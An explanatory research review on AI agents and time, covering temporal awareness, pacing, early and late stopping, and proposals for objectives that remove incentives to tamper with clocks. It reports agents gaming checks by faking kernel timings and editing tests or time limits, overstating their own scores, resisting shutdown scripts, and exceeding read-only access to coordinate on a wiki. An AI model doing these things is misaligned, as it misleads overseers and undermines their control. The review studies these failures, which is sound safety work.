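The score averages how often the agent checked when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. An agent that always checks scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, the same as one that guesses. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored more than 65% with them. Timestamps led most models to use tools more often in both kinds of case, so they caught more stale information but also repeated more searches needlessly.

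Telling the models outright how much time had elapsed helped little, so subtracting timestamps was not their main difficulty. They seem to have paid little attention to time at all. Cheng and colleagues could read the reasoning of the Qwen3 models, and fewer than 4% of those reasoning texts contained a timestamp. Models also used tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they judged how much time had passed by the number of turns. Both this study and the negotiations indicate that telling an agent the time solves only part of the problem, because the agent must also recognise what the time means for its next action.

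### Why the studies seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues concluded that language models have some awareness of passing time, while Cheng and colleagues called agents "temporally blind", but the two experiments tested different things. Wang and colleagues asked about the time a model takes to write, which is reflected in the length of the text. Cheng and colleagues asked about gaps between messages, which aren't visible in the text unless somebody adds a timestamp.

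Wang and colleagues also found that models wrote shorter answers when users said they were in a hurry. Answers were on average 10.6% shorter on easy general-knowledge questions and 5.5% shorter on hard science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. This may have nothing to do with time, since a user in a hurry may simply want a short answer. A better test was a game in which the model had to reach a bomb on a grid before it exploded, and every 500 tokens of reasoning took five seconds off the countdown. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote less at each step as time ran out, while a larger Qwen model, which wrote briefly throughout, hardly changed.

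Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, was much more pessimistic, concluding that training on natural language cannot reliably teach a model to respect deadlines. Marín asked small models whether a deadline had passed. In one scenario, a chemical spill required a response within 20 minutes and the alert was 25 minutes old. Three models answered every question correctly when the wording was conversational, but their scores fell to 75%, 62.5% and 37.5% when the prompt had a stricter format and required a yes or no answer.

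The experiment is too small to support the conclusion, though the sensitivity to wording is worrying. It had eight scenarios, so each changed a score by 12.5 percentage points. The second test also used a stricter method of reading the answers, which could account for some of the drop. Two models reportedly answered yes to everything and scored 0%, which is hard to reconcile with a design where yes was the right answer in half the scenarios. Training has also worked in other studies. The small model in Siavoshian and colleagues' study learned to use timestamps almost perfectly, and Cheng and colleagues got large improvements by training open models on human preferences about when to check.

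Most of these results come from models that were old by late 2026. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and other models of that generation, the strongest models Cheng and colleagues tested included o3 and o4-mini, and Sehgal and colleagues used nothing newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their percentages are not estimates for Astra or Fable. AgentTime tested those newer models but did not repeat the earlier experiments, so it cannot show how much better those models would handle stale information or negotiations.

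### Working for a requested time

AgentTime's largest experiment added one instruction to each task, which was to work for a full stated period and do the task as well as possible. Each agent was given three different periods for every task, in separate runs. The longest was typically 16 times the shortest. Across the benchmark, the periods ranged from one minute to 60 hours, although only four tasks had periods longer than 8.3 hours.

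Ofengenden and Andriushchenko counted a run as on time if it lasted between 95% and 105% of the requested period.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error | Change in runtime when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times longer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times longer |

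Most of Astra's errors were small overruns. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It adjusted its working time more when the task had no natural end. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

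Fable could read a clock, but it often checked too late. Asked in Codex to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time, and only then began to pace itself. It answered after 15 minutes. The researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code to find out whether the harness explained Fable's poor timekeeping. Changing the harness affected both models somewhat, but Astra adjusted to the requested times much better than Fable in both harnesses, so most of the difference came from the model.

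An agent can finish on time without having used the time. In 74 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent re-checked earlier work. In another 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command that lasted until the period was over. Fable once had its answer to a science question about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

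These agents were told to fill the time, and re-checking was probably a better way to do that than sleeping, so the 74 runs are not evidence that Astra has a drive to check its work. Some of the checks may also have been useful, but the longest request produced the same score as the shortest in nearly two-thirds of tasks, a higher score in about a quarter, and a lower one in the rest. There was only one run for each request, so chance probably explains some of the differences in both directions.

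### Training a model to use its time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that Astra's skill could come from reinforcement learning that emphasised instructions about duration. Their experiments can't confirm this, but Ma and colleagues have shown that such training is possible.

Ma and colleagues gave models a timer tool that reported the elapsed time. They first had a model imitate examples of problems solved within a time limit, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. A run that exceeded the limit earned nothing. A wrong answer within the limit earned a small fixed reward, and a correct one earned more, plus a bonus proportional to

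$$U(t) = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \times \frac{t}{T_{\max}}\right),$$

where $t$ is the time used and $T_{\max}$ is the limit.

They then tested models with limits set at three-quarters of the time each model normally took. The trained 8-billion-parameter model finished 53% of competition mathematics problems on time, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training. On GPQA the figures were 52% and 36%. The trained model called a tool on every problem, whereas Qwen3-14B did so on at most 10% of them, so a timer is of little use to a model that has not learned to check it. On an easier set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model without this training, finished 75% on time, compared with 56% for the trained model.

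The bonus also rewards slowness. A correct answer given halfway to the limit earns 71% of the bonus, and the same answer given just before the limit earns nearly all of it. Ma and colleagues wanted their model to use extra time to improve its answers, but a model that already has the right answer also earns more by waiting or checking than by stopping. A designer who wants an agent to stop when the task is done would have to remove this bonus or replace it with a penalty for unnecessary time.

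### Stopping too late and stopping too early

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven systems in which several language-model agents work together. Agents needlessly repeated completed steps in 15.7% of the failures, did not recognise the conditions for ending their work in 12.4%, and ended it too early in 6.2%.

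Overrunning was therefore the more common fault in these systems, but the agents that overran were not usually being too careful. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of failures and incorrect checks 9.1%, and an agent may repeat a step without learning whether it was right the first time. The percentages are shares of all recorded failures, so they do not measure the proportion of runs that went on too long. The study used older models, including GPT-4o, and some of the failures depended on how the systems passed messages between agents.

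Reasoning models provide clearer cases of excessive checking. These models write out their working before they answer, and they often continue after reaching a result. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems and found that reflection after the first answer rarely changed it. Stopping the reflection once a candidate answer appeared reduced reasoning text by 24.5%, but it also reduced accuracy by 2.9%, because some of the extra checking did catch errors.

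A model may have the information it needs to stop sooner. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small program to predict from a model's internal activity whether an intermediate answer was correct. When they used the predictions to decide when to end the reasoning, the model wrote 24% less text without losing accuracy.

On long tasks, stopping too early can be a bigger problem. In preliminary work for AgentTime, agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch and were not told how long to work. GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about half an hour, whatever the task, and its programs passed 82.0% of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and passed 96.8%. Sol often stopped while its programs still had faults, but the models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that Sol would have caught up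 with another hour.

Sol also overestimated how well it had done. After the agents had finished, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them to predict their scores. Sol sometimes gave itself more than 90% for programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 typically underestimated its score by more than 10 percentage points, but on one especially difficult program, both agents guessed about 70% when their scores were 7% and 14.5%.

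No study described here measures both excessive checking and early stopping in the same current agents on the same tasks. The evidence suggests that which is more common depends on the task. Reasoning models tend to check too much on short problems where their first answer is right. On long programming tasks, agents may stop too soon because they overlook errors or are overconfident in the result.

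### How close is this to Bostrom's argument?

Bostrom's agent keeps checking because it correctly sees that a small chance of error remains and it loses nothing by trying to reduce that chance. An overconfident agent lacks the doubt that should keep it working. If Sol believes that a broken program is nearly perfect, it stops when another check would be most valuable. Opus 5 doubted its work more and worked longer, which fits Bostrom's reasoning better, but two models are too few to show that doubt caused the longer runs.

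The sleeping agents also don't fit the argument well. In 14 runs, Astra slept even though it had spare time, a task it could still check and an instruction to do its best. An agent trying to make success as likely as possible would have used that time to run another test, however unlikely the test was to find a fault. The agents also didn't work for unusually long periods when nobody set a duration or a time limit. Even Fable's median run lasted only 13 minutes.

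Redundant checking in reasoning models is closer to the paperclip agent's behaviour. If training rewards a correct final answer and does not penalise extra text, another check does not reduce the reward, as is true for the paperclip agent. A model could therefore learn to check too much, though neither study of redundant reasoning establishes that this is the cause. Unlike the paperclip agent, these models eventually give an answer, and they do not seek more computers or invent better instruments to settle their remaining doubt. They may have learned a habit of checking that was useful on average in training, without weighing the value of each further check.

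A direct test would give an agent a finished task that it could still correct, set no duration, and vary the score penalty for each check. If Bostrom's argument applied, the agent would check more as the penalty fell. None of the experiments above varied that penalty.

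## Have AI systems altered timers, time limits or end signals?

They have, many times, but in most known cases the timer was measuring the speed of a program the agent had written. Falsifying the measurement improved the agent's score but gave it no extra time. There are fewer cases of agents trying to prolong their own runs, and those are harder to interpret.

| Behaviour | What the agent gains | Evidence |
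|---|---|---|
| Faking a measured duration | A better score for speed | Strong: several groups have caught hundreds of cases |
| Extending the time allowed | A passed test or more time to work | Limited: one developer's report, one small experiment and one outside investigation |
| Interfering with an end signal | A chance to finish the task | Mixed: repeated tests found it, but researchers dispute the cause |
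| Finding out when a run will end | A better plan for the time left | Weak: one outside investigation |

### Faked durations

Most of this evidence comes from one kind of programming task, in which researchers ask agents to write faster GPU kernels and score the kernels by their running time. GPUs are the chips that AI models run on, which carry out many calculations at once, and kernels are the small programs that run on GPUs. Researchers set these tasks because a faster kernel saves money every time somebody uses the model.

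This measurement can miss some of the GPU's work. A program places work for the GPU in a queue and continues without waiting for the result, so whoever writes the test has to choose which queues the timer covers. Suppose a reference kernel takes 3 milliseconds, and an agent writes a new one that also takes 3 milliseconds but puts nearly all its work in a second queue. If the timer covers only the first queue, which empties after 0.1 milliseconds, the new kernel appears to be 30 times as fast as the reference.

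Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels, rewarding it for speedup over a reference program. In their first attempt, 82 of the 250 programs it produced (32.8%) ran work on extra queues that the timer did not wait for. The reported speedup was 18 times, although the computation ran at the same speed as before. The researchers concluded that rewording the prompt would not solve the problem, and changed the timer to wait for every queue. With this and other safeguards, their final model achieved an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

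The model found the loophole by trial and error and the reward reinforced it, much as the *Road Runner* agent learned to let the coyote catch it. Li and colleagues say that such tricks cannot be predicted before training. They learned of another from users on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which the program returned an empty placeholder and did the calculation only when the grader checked the answer, after the clock had stopped.

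Measuring more often would not have exposed either trick. To reduce random error, Li and colleagues timed each program over 30 minutes and repeated any surprisingly good result on another GPU. But if a program hides its work from the timer, every measurement is wrong in the same way.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA report a larger count in *SOL-ExecBench*, their benchmark of 235 kernel problems. They ran agents on all the problems and rejected 589 of about 4,060 submissions (14.5%) for exploiting the evaluation.

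| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Overrode the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work in a queue the timer did not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned a stored answer while the timer ran | 67 | 1.6% |
| All rejected submissions, including rarer kinds | 589 | 14.5% |

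Agents tampered with the clock itself only in the 134 submissions that overrode timing functions. When an agent hid its work, the clock ran correctly but stopped too soon. The clock also ran correctly when an agent returned a stored answer, but the program it timed did almost nothing.

Some of the hidden work may have been innocent. Programmers also use extra queues legitimately, to run several jobs at once, and Lin and colleagues banned them as a precaution. In one case, an agent recorded a series of GPU jobs to replay, but the recording missed the main calculation. The first run produced the right answer and passed the check, while the timed replays did no work. Lin and colleagues call this a particularly sophisticated exploit, but a programmer could do the same thing by accident.

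The benchmark's scoring formula shows what a false reading is worth. Let $T_k$ be the kernel's recorded time, $T_b$ the time of a good existing kernel, and $T_{\min}$ the shortest time that the chip could achieve in theory. The score is

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\min}}{(T_k - T_{\min}) + (T_b - T_{\min})}.$$

If $T_b$ is 100 and $T_{\min}$ is 50, a kernel recorded at 100 scores 50 / (50 + 50) = 0.5, one recorded at 75 scores 50 / (25 + 50) = 0.67, and one recorded at 50 scores 1. An agent with an ordinary kernel could therefore get a perfect score by halving the clock reading. A reading below 50 would imply an impossible speed, which Lin and colleagues treat as a reason to investigate, so a moderate lie is safer for the agent than a large one. Li and colleagues' basic reward had no such ceiling, because it was a ratio of two times, which grows without limit as the second approaches zero.

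An undetected false reading could also spread without further training. The agents worked in rounds, and after each round the system showed the accepted solutions to the next group, which could build on them. A kernel with a falsified time would have looked like one of the best examples to copy. Lin and colleagues also planned to use the fastest accepted kernels as the standard for later submissions, so they had people review every candidate.

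The 14.5% includes only submissions that the checks caught. It also counts submissions, not agents, so an agent that tried the same trick five times could add five to the total.

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's model o3. On a kernel task, an early version of o3 cheated in 6 of 24 runs by overwriting the grader's timer or copying the grader's answer. METR counts both methods together, so fewer than six runs may have involved the timer. In one example, the released version of o3 copied the answer the grader had already calculated and also turned off the step that made the timer wait for the GPU to finish.

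On another METR task, the agent had to make a model-training script run faster without changing its result. The early version of o3 cheated in all 21 runs, for example by preparing the result in advance so that the script seemed to finish quickly.

These rates come from tasks where cheating was unusually common. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, the set of research tasks that includes these two, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they ran in a different harness.

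To find cheating on RE-Bench, METR's staff looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run of any task where they found a hack. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious transcripts for people to review. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cases that the other caught, so the true totals could be higher.

### Extending the time allowed

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, a system that used language models to propose research ideas, run experiments and write up the results. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to raise the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A higher limit would have given it more time to do its work. In another run, it wrote a script that kept restarting itself. Sakana's report is anecdotal, covers an early system and doesn't measure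 how often this behavior occurred. The company advised users to run the system in a sandbox.

A later experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety tested what agents would do when they could not meet a time limit honestly. Each agent had to write a Python program that sorted lists of up to 10,000 numbers, and it could edit every file, including the tests. An honest program could meet the two looser of the four time limits, but none could meet the other two, 0.1 and 0.01 milliseconds.

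They combined these limits with three levels of threat. Some prompts said that failure would lead to the agent's replacement, some said it would lead to restrictions, and some contained no threat. Half the prompts also forbade changes to the tests and time limits. Four models from 2025 each attempted all 24 combinations once.

No model cheated when an honest solution was possible, but GPT-5 mini cheated in all 12 of its runs when there was none. The researchers then repeated the experiment with two more sets of prompts. One left out the encouragement to be creative and consider every option, and the other banned each known trick by name.

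| Model | Runs with cheating, first prompts (24 runs) | Runs with cheating, calmer prompts (36 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 5 |

The totals include several kinds of cheating. In the first round, Llama cheated only by raising the time limit, while GPT-5 mini never raised it and mostly prepared the sorted lists in advance. Opus used both methods. Gemini used the widest range of methods, and in one run it changed the clock function so that a program appeared to take a thousandth of its real time. With one run per combination, small differences between the models mean little. Opus's fall from 10 to 1 is large enough to suggest that the original prompts had encouraged much of its cheating.

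Agents that raised the limit often said they were correcting an error. In one run with the calmer prompts, Opus suggested that somebody had typed 0.01 milliseconds and meant 1 or 10. That is a reasonable guess, since nobody could meet the limit, but it does not excuse an agent that had been told to leave the limit alone. When the researchers asked a second model to look for cheating from the code changes alone, it often classed a raised limit as a repair.

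The time limit in this experiment applied to the sorting program, not to the agent's run, so an agent that raised it passed the test without getting more time to work. The experiment shows that some agents will edit a time limit to avoid failing, but it doesn't show that they will do so to keep running.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes a study that found the same response to impossible tasks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic created impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

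Agents can also gain time without editing a limit. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, an outside investigation published in 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by agents working on timed research questions. The agents were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they found a way to post on a little-used German wiki, where they exchanged answers and techniques. The investigators believe the agents were running inside OpenAI, based on the names the agents gave themselves, the network addresses they used and visits to the wiki from OpenAI's offices.

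In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds to answer the first question, a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds, and then only 65 seconds to answer a follow-up question. Many agents received the same questions, so an agent that had already seen a follow-up could post it for the others. An agent that read the post at the start of its break had 2,675 seconds to find the answer, about 41 times as long as the task allowed. The deadline did not change, but the agent could start work earlier. In the week after 16 June, when they began to coordinate on a large scale, the agents made about 13,000 edits to the wiki.

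### Interfering with an end signal

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple questions to answer on a computer they could control. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next question would run a script that shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and completed the series.

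This case resembles an agent blocking an end signal to earn more points much more closely than a faked duration does. The signal ended the run, so a model that blocked it could keep working. But the models also had a simpler reason to interfere, because their instructions were to finish the questions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied that the instructions were ambiguous. A model had to complete its questions and also accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, and the prompt did not make clear which took priority. When they stated that the shutdown did, even if questions went unanswered, the models they tested stopped interfering with the shutdown.

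Palisade later tested more models and more explicit instructions. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading systems can resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could instead be evidence against widespread resistance.

The same paper distinguishes three claims. The first is that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations. A stronger claim is that some future systems will also do so unless somebody takes substantial steps to prevent it. The strongest is that, without such steps, some future systems will resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results directly support only the first claim. A model that interferes with a script to finish a few easy questions provides little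 evidence about what a model would do if the stakes were enormous and the reason for the shutdown were clear.

The results also depend heavily on the test's wording. Another group of researchers condensed the test into a single message, which showed the model a conversation in which two questions had been answered, three tasks remained and the next request would shut the machine down. A second model judged each response. In the basic version, o1-preview tried to prevent the shutdown in 61% of its responses. This fell below 5% when the message included a sentence telling it to allow shutdown, not to avoid shutdown or not to cheat, and rose to 94% when the message included a sentence merely saying that it had access to the files. Three Claude models always carried on normally.

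Some responses counted as hacks even though they did not involve the end signal, because the judge looked for attempts to inspect files as well as attempts to stop the shutdown. In one response, o3 said it had found the remaining questions in a file, and then answered all of them. It had made up the file, since the test was a single message and gave it no computer to search. Even if the file had existed, reading ahead would have let o3 finish its work without touching the shutdown script.

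The same researchers wrote a more realistic version in which the model was checking and finding the prime factors of large numbers, with no mention of further tasks after the shutdown. o3 tried to prevent the shutdown in 27% of responses when it saw the contents of the shutdown script early in the conversation, 11% when it saw them late, and none when it never saw them. It did so in 29% of responses with the original questions.

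In that original version, o3 carried on normally only 7% of the time. Most of its other responses fitted neither category, because it gave random numbers or made up tasks. In the realistic version, it carried on normally in at least 70% of responses. These results suggest that part of o3's odd behaviour arose because the test was artificial. They cannot show whether leaving out the mention of further tasks caused the change, because the researchers also changed the work and the conversation.

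All the models in these single-message tests were more than a year old by late 2026, so the percentages should not be read as estimates for current systems.

### Finding out when a run will end

An agent that could delay its deadline would benefit from knowing when that deadline is. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 2026 investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. The agents are believed to be from internal OpenAI runs. A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows a program is still running, so the time of the last one shows roughly when the program stopped.

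Trying to find out when a run will end isn't tampering. An agent could use that information to save its results in time, which most designers would welcome, or to decide when to change a counter. The investigators at collusion.wiki could read the agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them, and they did not know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. The posts therefore show that agents can try to find out how long a run will last, but give little indication of why these agents did.

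### Shortcuts, misreadings and a use for more time

An agent may change a timer because similar changes earned reward in training, because it believes its instructions permit the change, or because it has a goal it could pursue further with more time. A transcript can look much the same in all three cases, but the agent's response to new instructions helps distinguish the cases.

If an agent cheats because it has misunderstood what the user wants, a clear instruction should stop it. METR tested this on a task that asked o3 to speed up a training script. It added a sentence or two to the prompt and recorded how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat.

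| Addition to the prompt | Responses that planned to cheat (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The script will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With 20 responses per prompt, a difference of two or three could be chance. METR also showed o3 its plan to copy the grader's answer and disable the timing check in the kernel task, and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its hacks were what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain some of its behaviour, but not this case.

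A shortcut learned in training explains the kernel cases better. o3 received no reward in METR's tests, but it had probably trained on similar tasks where high scores were rewarded. Li and colleagues' model shows that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of habit when the timer has a loophole. The interference by o1-preview looks different, because it nearly disappeared after one added sentence. Ambiguous instructions explain this well, though a model might also have learned to ignore shutdown warnings unless a prompt tells it otherwise.

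None of these studies tests separately for a goal that benefits from more time. Faking a kernel's speed or raising the limit on a sorting program doesn't lengthen the agent's run, so neither is evidence of such a goal. Stopping a shutdown does lengthen the run, but in Palisade's test the model had also been told to finish, which could explain its behavior. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test whether a model still blocks the shutdown signal after it has completed everything it was asked to do, in a setting where more time could serve some other goal.

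NIST counts an unintended solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. This definition suits a benchmark because a false time gives a false score whatever caused it. It is less useful for predicting whether an agent will respect a deadline, because a misread instruction and a habit from training need different remedies.

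A person can falsify a clock without wanting to work longer. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models did, but on rare occasions someone has failed to start the clock on time.

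## Can an objective be written so that changing the clock gains nothing?

An agent can gain by tampering with the counter that sets its deadline, but if the deadline depends on the true time instead, the agent can't be sure it has passed. Several researchers have proposed changing an agent's objective, or how it plans, so that it has no reason to interfere with its controls. Most of this work concerns reward programs and off switches, so applying it to clocks takes some extra steps.

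Two earlier examples can serve as tests. In one, an agent earns 1 point per step until its counter reads 1,000, and resetting the counter, which takes 50 steps, raises its total from 1,000 points to 1,950. In the other, the clock in the paperclip factory reads 17:10, and the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 that the 17:00 deadline hasn't passed.

### Judging the future by the present rule

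A reward function (RF) is the rule, usually a computer program, that turns what happens into a number. An agent that can rewrite the program can make it return higher numbers. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could alter any part of their own code, proposed that such a program should evaluate its plans with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation.

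If the reward function counts points until the counter reads 1,000, that limit is part of the reward function. An ordinary agent could gain by changing the limit to 2,000. A current-RF agent has no reason to do so, because it would evaluate the plan by the present reward function, which doesn't count points after 1,000.

A current-RF agent may still have a reason to stop other people from changing its reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. An ordinary agent would change the reward function so that rocks and diamonds are both worth a point, then collect everything. A current-RF agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. A current-RF agent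 that plans as if it will always follow its present reward function has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

A designer who may need to bring a deadline forward should therefore prefer an agent that ignores future changes to its rule. An agent that foresees such changes would protect the deadline from accidental ones, but it would also resist changes the designer wants to make.

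Neither kind of planning prevents the reset. The counter's reading is an input to the rule, so a current-RF agent still expects 1,950 points when it applies the present rule to a future in which the counter is back at zero. Everitt and colleagues treat false inputs as a separate problem, with examples such as a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

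Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw readings. An agent that resets its step counter after 1,000 steps still believes that 1,000 steps have passed, so the reset earns it nothing. This works only if the reward program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to alter the model that produces them.

A deadline based on the agent's beliefs about the time brings back the other problem, because at 17:10 the agent still gives some weight to the chance that it has time left. The designer could set a threshold, so that work counts only while the agent is more than 50% sure that the deadline is ahead. The small doubt at 17:10 would then no longer affect the reward, but the agent would have a reason to avoid clocks. An agent that is 60% sure it has time left is certain to earn the reward if it doesn't look at a clock,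 but has only a 60% chance of earning it if it does.

Everitt and colleagues describe another method that could apply to clocks. The agent uses the reward function that would have existed if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. For a deadline, the agent would use the reading the counter would have shown if the agent had left it alone. That hypothetical counter reaches 1,000 on time whatever the agent does to the real one. But the agent has to estimate the hypothetical reading, so it can still doubt whether the deadline has passed.

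### Leaving the timer out of the plan

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that plans in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. The real agent has a timer, and its software makes it do nothing after a set number of steps. The model contains no such timer. The agent works out the best action in the model and takes that action in the real world.

At step 950, this agent's model predicts that it will keep working indefinitely whether or not it resets the counter. Resetting would take 50 steps and bring no benefit, so the agent leaves the counter alone. The agent also never has to decide whether its time is up, because the software stops it.

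However, the agent plans past its deadline. At step 990, it might order wire that will arrive at step 1,200. Like truncation in reinforcement learning, the timer limits how long the agent acts but not how far ahead its objective extends. Koen Holtman also warns that an agent may have indirect reasons to interfere with an emergency stop button, even if its model treats the button as having no effect. The agent might find that threatening people gets more paperclips made, and that the threats work better if it first blocks their access to the button.

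Holtman's paper also describes an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. If this agent's model did include the counter, a short enough horizon could remove its reason to reset. At step 950, the agent can earn 50 points honestly before the run ends. If it looks $N$ steps ahead and starts the 50-step reset instead, it expects $N - 50$ points, so resetting earns more only if $N$ is above 100. If the reset took 5 steps, the agent could wait until step 995 to start it, and resetting would earn more for any $N$ above 10.

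### Compensating the agent for stopping

Stuart Armstrong, whose argument about satisficers came up earlier, also developed a method called utility indifference. When the end signal arrives, the agent's utility rises by as much as the agent would have expected to gain by continuing. In symbols, the compensation is

$$C = V_{\text{continue}} - V_{\text{stop}},$$

where each $V$ is the expected utility still to come. Nobody has to hand anything over, because the compensation is only a number in the objective.

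Suppose an agent earns one point for each step it works, and an end signal is due at step 1,000. If the agent blocked the signal, it could work until someone cut the power at step 2,000. If it lets the signal arrive, it keeps the 1,000 points it has earned and receives another 1,000 in compensation. Blocking the signal would take 50 steps that earn no points, leaving the agent with 1,950 points instead of 2,000, so it lets the signal arrive.

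The compensation has to be accurate. If the designer sets it at 900, stopping on time is worth 1,900 points and the agent again does better by blocking the signal. If the designer sets it at 1,100, the agent gains 100 points by being stopped, so it has a reason to make sure the signal arrives and perhaps to forge it. The designer can avoid a fixed guess by calculating the compensation from the agent's own expectations. Holtman used a correction of this kind in an earlier design, but found it harder to interpret than leaving the unwanted influence out of the planning model.

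Even with exact compensation, the agent has no reason to keep the signal working. If the cable that carries the signal breaks and a repair takes 5 steps, an agent that repairs it finishes with 995 + 1,000 = 1,995 points. An agent that leaves it broken works until step 2,000 and earns 2,000. The 2015 paper "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, sets out conditions for a corrigible agent. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts, these include tolerating shutdown and tending to repair broken shutdown buttons. Indifference can make an agent tolerate shutdown, but it can't provide the tendency to repair the button.

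An indifferent agent might also destroy the equipment for an unrelated reason. In Holtman's example, the agent does not care what signal its control terminal sends but could melt the terminal down for paperclips. He suggests putting the terminal far away and supplying cheaper metal near the factory. The agent also has no reason to build an off switch into any helper it creates, and Holtman regarded the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

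Compensation does not settle any doubts an agent has about whether the stop signal is genuine. Those doubts do no harm if something outside the agent cuts it off, but they can matter if the agent has to stop itself.

### Capping the reward

Holtman considers a paperclip agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts the paperclips made at each step. If the agent could make the sensor report $10^{10000}$ paperclips, even a 1% chance of success would make tampering worthwhile. Holtman therefore caps the reward at each step at $M$, a high estimate of what the agent could honestly produce. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the total can't exceed

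$$B = M + \gamma M + \gamma^2 M + \dots = \frac{M}{1 - \gamma}.$$

Holtman's example uses $M = 5{,}000$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 5,000 / 0.01 = 500,000.

Suppose honest work produces 4,000 paperclips per step, for a discounted total of 400,000, and a failed attempt at tampering leaves the agent with nothing. Tampering then has a higher expected total than honest work only if its chance of success is above 80%. The closer the cap $M$ is to honest output, the less the agent can gain by tampering, but a cap that is too low would remove its reason to improve its methods. Holtman suggests letting people update $M$ over time.

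A cap on each step does not limit the number of steps. At 0.99, the agent in the reset example still gains by resetting, because the cap applies both to the 50 steps it would have left without a reset and to the 1,000 steps it gets after one. A cap on the total for the run would help more. If the total can't exceed 1,000 points, an agent that has 950 at step 950 can earn the other 50 without resetting. An agent that has only 900 at that step would still gain 50 by resetting.

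The cap also makes it possible to set a penalty large enough to deter tampering. Without a cap, a large enough false reward could outweigh any fixed penalty. Holtman proposes placing sensors around the protected equipment and imposing a penalty of 200 times $B$ if they detect the agent. Even if the agent is 99% sure of escaping detection, its expected penalty is 0.01 × 200 × $B$ = 2$B$, twice the most it could gain. But Holtman warns that a very high penalty could lead the agent to divert resources into defending the area, which might endanger bystanders.

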